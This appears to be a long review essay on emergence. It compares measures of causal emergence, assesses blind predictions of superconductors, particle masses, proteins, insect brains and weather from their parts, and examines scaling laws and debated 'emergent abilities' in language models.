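The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017), in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, called the gain "a normalization issue". In the four-state example, the detailed experiment starts the system in group A three-quarters of the time, but the grouped experiment starts it there only half the time. If both use three-quarters, the grouped score becomes

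¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.81 bits

and the gain is gone. Aaronson added that someone who knows the detailed state can always work out the group, so they can predict at least as well as someone who knows only the group.

The problem is clearer with more states. Suppose the system has a thousand states instead of four. It moves at random among 999 of them, but stays in the last one if it starts there. The grouped score is still 1 bit, but the detailed score falls to 0.011 bits. Describing the random part more finely produces a large amount of causal emergence, even though nothing has changed at the large scale.

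In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replied that each scale needs its own experiment. To find out whether a switch controls a light, people try it up and down equally often. Under Aaronson's proposal, they would have to weight the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements that count as "up" and "down", which has nothing to do with how well the switch works. This is a good defence of effective information as a measure of control, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's point about prediction, which Hoel accepts in later work. In Hoel's 2026 paper, full knowledge of the smallest scale is presumably enough to predict a system's future, but "prediction is not the same thing as causation". For example, the exact positions of the particles in a room would predict a thermostat's reading, but the temperature is a better answer to what caused it.

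Effective information also depends on how the elements are grouped. The 2024 survey describes a network of four on-off elements with 1.15 bits of effective information. One way of pairing the elements raises this to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18. Hoel originally proposed using whichever grouping scores highest, but two groupings can tie. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, objects that interventions on Hoel's groups can be ambiguous. If the states in a group lead to different results, the instruction "put the system in group A" doesn't determine what will happen.

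Hoel has also argued that causal emergence doesn't depend on one formula. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures from fields including philosophy, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. Because the measures all depend on how reliably a cause produces its effect and how rarely the effect occurs without it, their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be.

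### The revised theory

Hoel's 2026 theory uses these two ingredients directly. It also excludes groupings that misrepresent how the detailed system behaves, which answers much of the complaint about ambiguity. The theory merges states step by step and records the gain in score at each step, rather than picking one best scale. In the four-state example, the score is 0.41 for the separate states, 0.58 after states 1 and 2 merge, and 1 after state 3 joins them. A system has more *emergent complexity* if its gains are spread over many steps.

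The new score can rise when states are grouped even if effective information does not, and even when the experiments at the two scales match. One of Hoel's examples has eight states in two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping. The new score divides effective information by the maximum possible for that number of states, so it rises from 1/3 to 1. The revised theory thus avoids Aaronson's objection by changing the normalisation. The score now measures how free a description is of randomness and overlap, and it can rise without the description carrying any more information about the future.

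The method is also hard to apply to large systems. Twenty states can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways, so Hoel proposes approximations that avoid checking every grouping. Hoel's paper follows only one chosen path through the scales, but in *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to a system's full structure of scales. They argue that even in simple systems, a small fraction of the possible scales matter, and that these form a hierarchy.

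### Other measures of emergence

*Software in the Natural World*, a 2024 paper by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, compares emergent levels to software. A programmer can usually work out what a program will do next without knowing the voltages in the chip. Similarly, a large-scale description is closed if knowing the details below it would not improve predictions of how it will change. The groups in the four-state example meet this condition, because knowing which of the first three states the system is in doesn't help predict the next group. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is valid, not that it adds anything, and that a description that lumps all the states together is trivially closed. But closure is more useful than causal strength for Anderson's question, because it identifies the variables we can forecast without following the components. Closure also extends Israeli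 and Goldenfeld's test to systems that involve chance.

Rosas also helped develop a measure that compares a whole with its separate parts. Take the direction of a flock of birds. The measure is the information that the flock's direction now gives about its direction later, minus the information that each bird gives, added up over all the birds:

Ψ = I(flock now; flock later) − Σ I(bird now; flock later)

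A positive Ψ counts as emergence. Ψ can miss emergence in large groups, because birds in a flock carry much of the same information and Ψ subtracts it once for each bird. Suppose the flock as a whole gives 1.5 bits of information about its own future, and each of ten birds gives the same single bit. Then Ψ is 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, although the flock gives half a bit more than the birds do together. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the repeated information, which raises the result to 0.5 in this example. They report that the corrected measure detects emergence in simulated flocks and in recordings of real ones.

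The flock may still be predictable from its birds even when Ψ is positive, because the formula takes the birds one at a time. Someone who knew the states of all ten together could predict at least as well as someone who knew only the flock's direction.

In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) measure a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. They examine how closely models can describe a set of data as complexity increases, and treat several sudden improvements as the sign of emergence. This method needs no assumption about probabilities, but no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

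Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, offer a general framework for measures of emergence and note that existing measures can rank the same system differently. They define emergence as the improvement of a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining. In one example, they reduce two networks of 450 nodes to 9 communities each. Three measures of how well connected the network is all rise in one case and all fall in the other. The framework makes the observer's choices explicit but doesn't determine which are right, so a system has no single degree of emergence until someone specifies the property and the coarse-graining.

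### What the measures have predicted

Researchers have mostly used these measures to describe behaviour that people had already observed. *Reconciling emergences* (2020), which set out the theory behind Ψ, applied it to the Game of Life, simulated flocks and recordings of brain activity. McKenzie describes a study that used Hoel's measures to compare networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. Such work can show the scale at which a system looks most orderly, but none of these results is a blind prediction. A blind prediction would require using a measure to find a good large-scale variable in an unfamiliar system, then using that variable to forecast something nobody had yet seen.

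## The record of predicting real materials, proteins and brains from their parts

Theorists have made good blind predictions by calculating from the parts, without using any measure of emergence. These predictions test the constructionist hypothesis directly, but those that rely heavily on earlier experiments support it less than those calculated from the laws alone.

### Hydrogen sulphide under pressure

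In 2014 theorists calculated that hydrogen and sulphur at 200 gigapascals, about two million times atmospheric pressure, would form a crystal with the formula H₃S. They expected it to superconduct below about 200 K, or −73 °C. The highest superconducting temperature on record at the time was 164 K.

They first had to find the crystal. A computer generated random arrangements of the atoms, calculated the energy of each from quantum mechanics, and combined or altered the best 60 per cent to make a new set. It repeated this until the best arrangement had stayed the same for more than 20 rounds. The theorists then calculated how the atoms in that crystal vibrate and how strongly the vibrations draw electrons into pairs. Finally, they put the results into the Allen–Dynes formula, a standard approximation for the temperature at which superconductivity begins:

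Tc = (ω/1.2) e^(−x), with x = 1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ))

Here ω is an average frequency of the vibrations, expressed as a temperature. λ is the strength of the coupling between vibrations and electrons, and μ* allows for the electrical repulsion between electrons. The theorists calculated that ω = 1,335 K and λ = 2.19, but they did not calculate μ*. They used the customary range of 0.1 to 0.13. With μ* = 0.1,

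x = (1.04 × 3.19) / (2.19 − 0.24) = 1.70

Tc = 1,112 K × 0.183 ≈ 204 K

With μ* = 0.13 the answer is 191 K.

Within weeks, a team in Mainz announced its result in *Conventional superconductivity at 190 K at high pressures* (2014). Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues gave a fuller report in *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures* (2015). They squeezed a sample a few hundredths of a millimetre wide between two diamonds and saw its resistance drop sharply to zero. Magnetic measurements confirmed a transition at 203 K.

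The experimenters set out to study ordinary hydrogen sulphide, H₂S, rather than to test the forecast for H₃S. They chose H₂S because it is easy to handle and because a different calculation had predicted that it would superconduct at about 80 K. Samples kept cold behaved roughly as that calculation predicted. When the experimenters let samples warm to room temperature under pressure, the superconducting transition temperature rose to about 200 K, a result that *Clathrate metal superhydrides under high-pressure conditions* calls unexpected. Drozdov and colleagues concluded that the H₂S had probably broken down into H₃S and other products, and cited the forecast as support. The forecast was therefore blind, since nobody could have steered the experiment towards it.

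But the agreement between 204 K and 203 K is partly luck, because the forecast was for 200 GPa and the 203 K sample was at about 155 GPa. *Nonadiabatic and anharmonic effects in high-pressure H3S and D3S superconductors* (Mishra and Margine, 2025) lists measurements of 175 to 185 K near 200 GPa, so the forecast was between 6 and 29 K too high.

Some errors in the 2014 calculation also seem to have cancelled. It treated the atoms as if they were on perfect springs, whose force is proportional to how far the atoms move. Errea, Calandra and colleagues (2015), in *Hydrogen sulphide at high pressure*, kept this assumption but sampled the vibrations more finely and solved the full equations instead of using the formula, which gives temperatures that are too low when the coupling is strong. They got 250 K. Hydrogen is so light that it moves too far for the spring assumption to hold, and correcting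 for this gave 194 K. The most complete of Mishra and Margine's methods gives 178 K at 200 GPa, within the measured range, and 213 K at 160 GPa, where experimenters have measured 184 to 203 K.

Another weakness is the value of μ*, which theorists choose partly by custom. Both later papers use 0.16, and Errea and colleagues note that their result accounts for the measured temperature at that value. Putting 0.16 into the 2014 formula lowers its prediction from 204 K to 178 K.

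Even so, an error of at most 29 K is impressive for a crystal that nobody had made and a temperature well above the record. But besides the laws of electrons and nuclei, the theorists used a formula based on the theory of pairing, which Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer worked out only after decades of experiments on superconductors. That theory also implies that light atoms favour superconductivity at higher temperatures because they vibrate quickly, which is why the physicist Neil Ashcroft suggested metallic hydrogen in 1968 and hydrogen-rich compounds in 2004. By contrast, Drozdov and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had explained superconductivity in the cuprates, so the prospects for reaching higher temperatures with them were unclear. The same quantum equation governs both kinds of material, but theorists could make forecasts for the hydrides because they had the right effective theory.

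### Hydrides up to 2026

Theorists also predicted several other *hydrides*, compounds of hydrogen with another element, before experimenters made them. In 2012 theorists predicted that the calcium hydride CaH₆ would superconduct at 220 to 235 K under 150 GPa. Experimenters made it a decade later, and *Superconducting Lithium Hydride in a Chemical Capacitor Setup* gives its measured superconducting temperature as 210 K at 160 GPa. The lanthanum hydride LaH₁₀, also predicted, superconducted at 250 to 260 K.

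The current record is at room temperature. Theorists at Jilin University in China predicted that LaSc₂H₂₄, a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen, would superconduct at 296 K under 250 GPa. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*, then made a compound of these elements and measured superconducting transitions between 271 and 298 K in different samples. X-rays showed that the crystal's repeating unit had almost exactly the predicted dimensions, with one side measuring 4.86 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) instead of 4.83. *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026) later traced the high transition temperature to scandium, which stretches some of the bonds between hydrogen atoms and softens their vibrations.

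This prediction was blind, but some of the people who made it also tested it. X-rays mainly reveal where the metal atoms are, so Song and colleagues estimated the number of hydrogen atoms from the crystal's volume, and got 24.3 where the formula has 24. Sven Friedemann, a physicist at the University of Bristol who was not involved, told Physics World in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* that the electrical measurements strongly suggest superconductivity, but that the X-ray data leave some doubt about which structure causes it. The team has not yet shown directly that the material expels magnetic fields, because the samples are too small. Physicists have also disputed earlier experiments on hydrides, although Rini reports in *Superconductivity Experts Speak Up for Hydride Research* that an independent analysis found the effect likely to be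 genuine.

The calculations were less helpful about how to make the compound. They showed that it should be stable from 167 GPa upwards, but the team had no success below about 250 GPa and ruined at least 70 pairs of diamonds during the experiments.

A list of successes also makes the method look better than it is. Before 2015, theorists had predicted superconducting temperatures of 50 to 235 K for many hydrides, but experimenters had measured none above 17 K. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) describes a forecast of 473 K for Li₂MgH₁₆, which Song and colleagues still listed only as a prediction. *Refining Tc Prediction in Hydrides via Symbolic-Regression-Enhanced Electron-Localization-Function-Based Descriptors* (2025) notes that most predicted temperatures for these materials have large error bars, and that a search through possible crystals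 cannot guarantee finding the one with the lowest energy. Many forecasts remain untested, so nobody can calculate a proper success rate.

Theorists are now looking for hydrides that superconduct without extreme pressure. *Pressure-Induced Phase Transition and Superconducting Properties of LiPdH2* (2026) examines one candidate.

### The proton and its relatives

Calculating the proton's mass comes closer to constructing a whole purely from fundamental laws. A proton consists of quarks held together by gluons, and about 95 per cent of its mass comes from the energy of these particles rather than the masses of the quarks. Physicists have had the equations for quarks and gluons since the 1970s, but at the energies inside a proton the particles interact too strongly for the usual approximations to work.

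In *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (2009), Dürr, Fodor and colleagues therefore replaced space and time with a grid, with quarks on the points and gluons on the links between them. They averaged over many random configurations, weighted much as statistical mechanics weights the arrangements of a magnet. They did this for three grid spacings, the smallest about a fifteenth of a millionth of a nanometre, and extrapolated the results to zero spacing. Many different grid versions of the theory have the same large-scale behaviour, a property called universality, so they could choose one that was convenient to compute.

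The calculation needs three numbers from experiment: the strength of the force and two quark masses. Dürr and colleagues fixed these by matching the measured masses of three particles, the pion, the kaon and the Xi. They then calculated nine other masses, all within about 3 per cent of the measured values. Their average mass for the proton and neutron was 0.936 GeV (billion electronvolts), with an uncertainty of about 0.03, compared with a measured value of 0.939.

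Physicists already knew these masses, so this was a derivation rather than a blind prediction. They had first spent almost 20 years on a simplified version that left out part of the quarks' influence on the gluons and whose results were off by about 10 per cent.

Later calculations have been precise enough to show how much heavier the neutron is than the proton. *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference* (Borsanyi and colleagues, 2015) found a difference of 1.51 MeV (million electronvolts), with an uncertainty of about 0.28 MeV. The measured difference is 1.29 MeV, only about a seventh of one per cent of either particle's mass.

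Grid calculations have also predicted a particle's mass before an experiment confirmed it. In 2002 an experiment called SELEX reported a particle with two charm quarks and a mass of 3,519 MeV. Grid calculations did not agree with that result, and in 2014 Brown, Detmold and colleagues calculated a mass of 3,610 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 30 MeV. Three years later the LHCb experiment at CERN found such a particle at 3,621 MeV, closer to the calculated mass than to the one SELEX had reported.

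These results are strong evidence for derivation from fundamental laws, but they cover single particles, not the large aggregates Anderson wrote about. Weinberg's example of something nobody could work out from quarks was the iron nucleus, which contains 56 protons and neutrons.

### Folding proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists predict that shape in two very different ways.

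One way to predict how a protein folds is to simulate its atoms. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, used a supercomputer built for this purpose to follow 12 small proteins, each with 10 to 80 amino acids, for up to a thousandth of a second. Since each step of such a simulation covers only a few millionths of a billionth of a second, this takes hundreds of billions of steps. The proteins repeatedly unfolded and folded again into the shapes that experimenters had found, so the simulation showed how they folded as well as their final shapes. But those shapes were already known, and these proteins are unusually small and quick to fold. The forces were also approximate, with some values adjusted to fit experiments, because nobody could solve the quantum equation for every atom at every step.

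The other way is to learn from proteins whose shapes are already known. Google DeepMind trained its neural network AlphaFold on the shapes of tens of thousands of proteins. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports how AlphaFold did in a 2020 contest to predict the unpublished shapes of proteins from their sequences. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was slightly less than one ångström, which is smaller than the width of an atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

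AlphaFold is a shortcut that makes accurate blind predictions, even for proteins far larger than those in the 2011 simulations. But finding the shortcut took decades of laboratory work on finished proteins, not reasoning upwards from atoms. The simulations are slower and less widely useful, but they are better evidence that a protein's shape follows from the forces between its atoms.

### Building an enzyme layer by layer

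A recent experiment used learning to make new proteins, and looked at which features have to be right before a protein works. Pandey, Proctor and colleagues (2026), in *Learning constructive models of emergent systems*, studied chorismate mutase, an enzyme that bacteria need in order to make certain amino acids. They proceeded as follows:

1. They lined up the sequences of 1,130 natural versions of the enzyme and measured how much each position varies.
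2. They sorted the positions into five layers, from those that hardly vary to those that vary most.
3. They trained a model in which each layer depends only on the one before it. If S₁ to S₅ are the amino acids in the five layers, the probability of a whole sequence is

P = P(S₁) P(S₂|S₁) P(S₃|S₂) P(S₄|S₃) P(S₅|S₄)

4. They started from 160 random sequences and adjusted each to satisfy one layer after another. They then tested the versions from every stage in bacteria whose growth depended on how well the enzyme worked.

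The first two layers covered most of the enzyme's core and the places where its reaction happens. By the third layer, the sequences appeared to fold properly. But they did almost nothing for the bacteria until they satisfied all five layers, even though the last two mostly affect the surface. Of the 160 finished designs, 34 worked about as well as the natural *E. coli* enzyme. Working designs differed from their nearest natural relative at up to 53 per cent of positions.

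Pandey and colleagues conclude that the fold is necessary for this enzyme but not sufficient. They inferred the folds rather than measuring them, using AlphaFold 3 (a later version of AlphaFold) and Rosetta (a program for modelling proteins). They also chose the order of the layers themselves, so the results don't show that evolution built the enzyme in that order.

They looked for particular amino acids that separated the working designs from the failures and found no obvious ones. The difference seems to depend on combinations of amino acids. In an earlier test on simulated evolution, a model that matched how often each letter appeared at each position, but ignored which letters appeared together, could not produce the fittest sequences.

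This agrees with Anderson's point that we can learn little from a list of parts about what they do together. The designs also succeeded as blind predictions, since nobody had seen these enzymes before. But Pandey and colleagues use "constructive" in a different sense from the constructionist hypothesis. Their model assembles an enzyme in steps that it learned from 1,130 existing enzymes.

### Worms and flies

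The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can use the map to reliably predict what a worm will do.

Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, show one reason. They stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a direct connection. The wiring map leaves these out. It also does not show how strong most connections are, or whether they excite or inhibit. Modellers can fill some of the gaps with recordings from real worms. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2024 for 136 of the neurons and simulated a body as well,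 and their virtual worm moved towards food in a realistic zigzag. But a model fitted to the behaviour of worms is only partly a prediction from neurons.

A fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and researchers completed a map of their connections in 2024. Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up its inputs, the total slowly decays, and the neuron fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers took the number of connections between neurons from the map, and used estimates of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the strength per connection, which was the same throughout the brain.

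When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They compared predictions like this with experiments, including new ones that used light to switch on neurons in living flies. About nine in ten predictions were correct. Some predictions concerned results that other researchers had already published, so only part of the test was blind.

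The fly's brain is larger than the worm's but easier to predict, partly because the questions were easier. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons become active in circuits for feeding and grooming, not how a fly behaves over a minute. Most of the fly's neurons also send all-or-nothing pulses, which suit a simple rule, whereas many of the worm's neurons send signals that vary smoothly. The fly model leaves out hunger, hormones and the brain's spontaneous activity, so it would probably do much worse on questions where these matter.

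Another fly model combined the wiring map with learning. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) kept the connections of 64 types of neuron fixed and trained the network to detect motion, letting the training set the unknown properties of the individual neurons. The resulting activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they had not trained the network on recordings of neurons. Their success depended on knowing what the visual system is for, which is a fact about the whole.

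The failures to model the worm are therefore weak evidence against the constructionist hypothesis. Modellers have not yet had the full laws of the worm's components, just as Maxwell did not have the full laws of molecules when he treated them as hard balls and got the wrong heat capacity for a gas.

### Weather

Weather forecasters have long had good physical laws for how the air behaves. Their physical models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of fluid motion to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture change in each. These equations are an effective theory that describes air in bulk, so the models don't track molecules. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate rules tuned to observations.

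Since 2022, machine-learning models have caught up with physical weather models and often outperformed them. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues described in 2023, was trained on 39 years of past weather data. It outperformed the leading European physical model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

Hurricane forecasting has been one of the clearest successes. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that a newer DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the 2026 season through 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up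 to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about equally well. These predictions were strictly blind, because the storms had not happened yet.

The learned models still depend on physical ones. Observations from weather stations and satellites have gaps, so forecasters combine them with short runs of a physical model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere, hour by hour. GraphCast and similar models start each forecast from one of these reconstructions. They also train on the reconstructions, so they partly learn how the fluid equations behave.

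### Constructing and learning

| What people predicted | What they started from | Blind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₃S superconducts | Quantum mechanics, pairing theory, a customary μ* | Yes | 191–204 K at 200 GPa; measured 175–185 K |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ superconducts | The same kind of theory | Yes | 296 K at 250 GPa; measured 271–298 K at 195–266 GPa |
| Masses of nine light particles | Quark theory and three measured masses | No | Within about 3 per cent |
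| Mass of a particle with two charm quarks | Quark theory and known masses | Yes | 3,610 MeV; measured 3,621 MeV |
| Shapes of 12 small proteins | Approximate forces between atoms | No | Folded to the known shapes |
| Shapes of proteins in the 2020 contest | Known shapes and related sequences | Yes | Typical error just under one ångström |
| New chorismate mutases | 1,130 natural sequences | Yes | 34 of 160 worked like the *E. coli* enzyme |
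| Active neurons in the fly | A wiring map and one adjusted number | Partly | About nine in ten correct |
| Paths of hurricanes in 2026 | Reconstructions of past weather | Yes | Up to 30 per cent better than official forecasts |

The calculations for superconductors and particles support the constructionist hypothesis because they construct an aggregate from laws about its components, usually with the help of an effective theory. AlphaFold and the learned weather models find patterns in existing aggregates, which shows that those aggregates are predictable but doesn't support the hypothesis. Anderson doubted only that we could construct wholes from the laws governing their parts, so he could have accepted AlphaFold without changing his mind. The hydride predictions are harder to reconcile with his view, although the theory behind them came from studying superconductors.

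In practice, researchers increasingly mix the two. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that picked out promising compounds of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium. Its developers made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct. They also made a compound that the system had rejected as unstable, and the result supported that prediction. The compounds were new, but chemists already knew of other superconductors made from the same three metals, so the system's predictions did not have to go far beyond known examples. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) reports two more discoveries made with machine learning.

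The difference between constructing and learning matters most when a system is unlike anything in the record. Sun and colleagues tested this for weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every storm of category 3 or above from a learned model's training data, then tested it on category 5 storms, the strongest kind, and its forecasts were much too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some of them there, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A physical model does not need earlier examples of strong storms in this way, because the same fluid equations apply to weak and strong storms.

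## Experiments on language models of increasing size

Developers of AI systems also have to extrapolate, training and measuring small models to predict what a much larger one will do before they pay for it. Most of this work concerns *language models*, neural networks that estimate which *token*, a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. A *parameter* is one of the network's adjustable numbers, most of which are weights. The *training loss* measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave a probability q to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln q, and the training loss is the average over a very large amount of text. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 11 per cent.

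A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's loss to its size, its data or the computing power that went into training it. One simple version is

L = aC^b + c

where C is the total amount of computation, and a, b and c come from fitting the formula to models that already exist. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If b were −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computation would cut the first term by about 11 per cent.

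### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of this formula. The company fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

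OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability, which was writing short programs in the language Python. It found that

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

held approximately for smaller models, and it registered predictions for GPT-4 before training had finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a trend from a row of zeros.

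OpenAI added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example was a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance on this task had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

A year earlier, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had pointed out that a model's abilities can change suddenly with size even when its loss changes smoothly. One example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It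 did little better than guessing at every size below 6 billion parameters, but scored 60 per cent with 280 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues compared the difficulty of predicting a language model's performance on a specific task, rather than its overall loss, to the difficulty of predicting the weather for one day rather than a whole season. The loss averages over a huge variety of text, so performance on one narrow task can change abruptly without visibly affecting the loss.

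In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named these jumps and traced the idea to Anderson's essay. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Their examples included arithmetic, answering questions truthfully and following instructions.

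One item on the list, a test called Word in Context, shows how wrong people's guesses could be. A model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of the same size. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded without the major changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

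The sizes on the list can vary, however, with the model and the training method. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to beat chance clearly on MMLU, but DeepMind's later model Chinchilla did so with 70 billion. For eight-digit addition, training a model to write out its working began to help at only 40 million parameters.

Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose series of essays *More Is Different for AI* had appeared that January. Steinhardt (2022), in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, gave four cases from the history of AI:

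- cheap storage made it practical for computers to learn from data (about 1995)
- faster computers made it practical to train deep neural networks (about 2015)
- GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt (2020)
- some networks suddenly learned a general rule long after they had memorised their training examples (2021).

Steinhardt concluded that future systems may differ in kind from present ones, and that trends will break more and more often. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for the second claim, and Steinhardt acknowledged that the selection had probably affected the pattern. Forecasters need guides besides extrapolation whether or not trends break more often, and Steinhardt (2022) proposed thought experiments as one in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*. Steinhardt still saw a place for extrapolation, and wrote that empirical findings often generalise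 surprisingly far.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores p⁵.

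| Chance of getting each digit right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As models grow, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this effect. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability 0.3, only about one in 400 of its five-digit answers will be perfect, so a test with 100 questions will probably show none.

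Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by asking models of the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict rule but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them just as strictly.

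We can apply the same arithmetic to GPT-3's three-digit sums. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right. That is still a large improvement, but it no longer looks sudden, especially since the largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the middle one. Digits are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but accuracy in their tests fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

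Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the researchers' university, presented their result under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The heading goes well beyond the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that they could draw a smooth curve through results that already existed. To make a forecast, someone has to choose the right score and extend the curve before the large model exists.

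### Thresholds in the loss

Exact success is also often what people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Snell, Wallace and colleagues make this reply in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They also still found a sudden improvement on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used a smoother score, the probability that a model gave to the correct option.

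Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied such cases most thoroughly, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on varying amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two collections of mathematical word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Du and colleagues also scored the two exams with smoother measures and still found the threshold.

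Models of different sizes but with the same loss did about equally well, so Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in toy models. The models gained each ability at nearly the same loss regardless of size, except that the smallest gained one ability at a different loss.

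A threshold can also come from a network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents an artificial retrieval task that a network can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump is an illusion, though it shows little about which everyday tasks have such a minimum. Someone who knows the minimum can predict the jump, even though it is sharp.

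### Models of the same size that turn out differently

Most scaling curves show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because developers start a network with random parameters and usually shuffle its data. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of different seeds at each size. They trained the models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

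At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful models rose gradually. Successful models did first appear suddenly, at three layers, well before most models succeeded. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with one based on loss.

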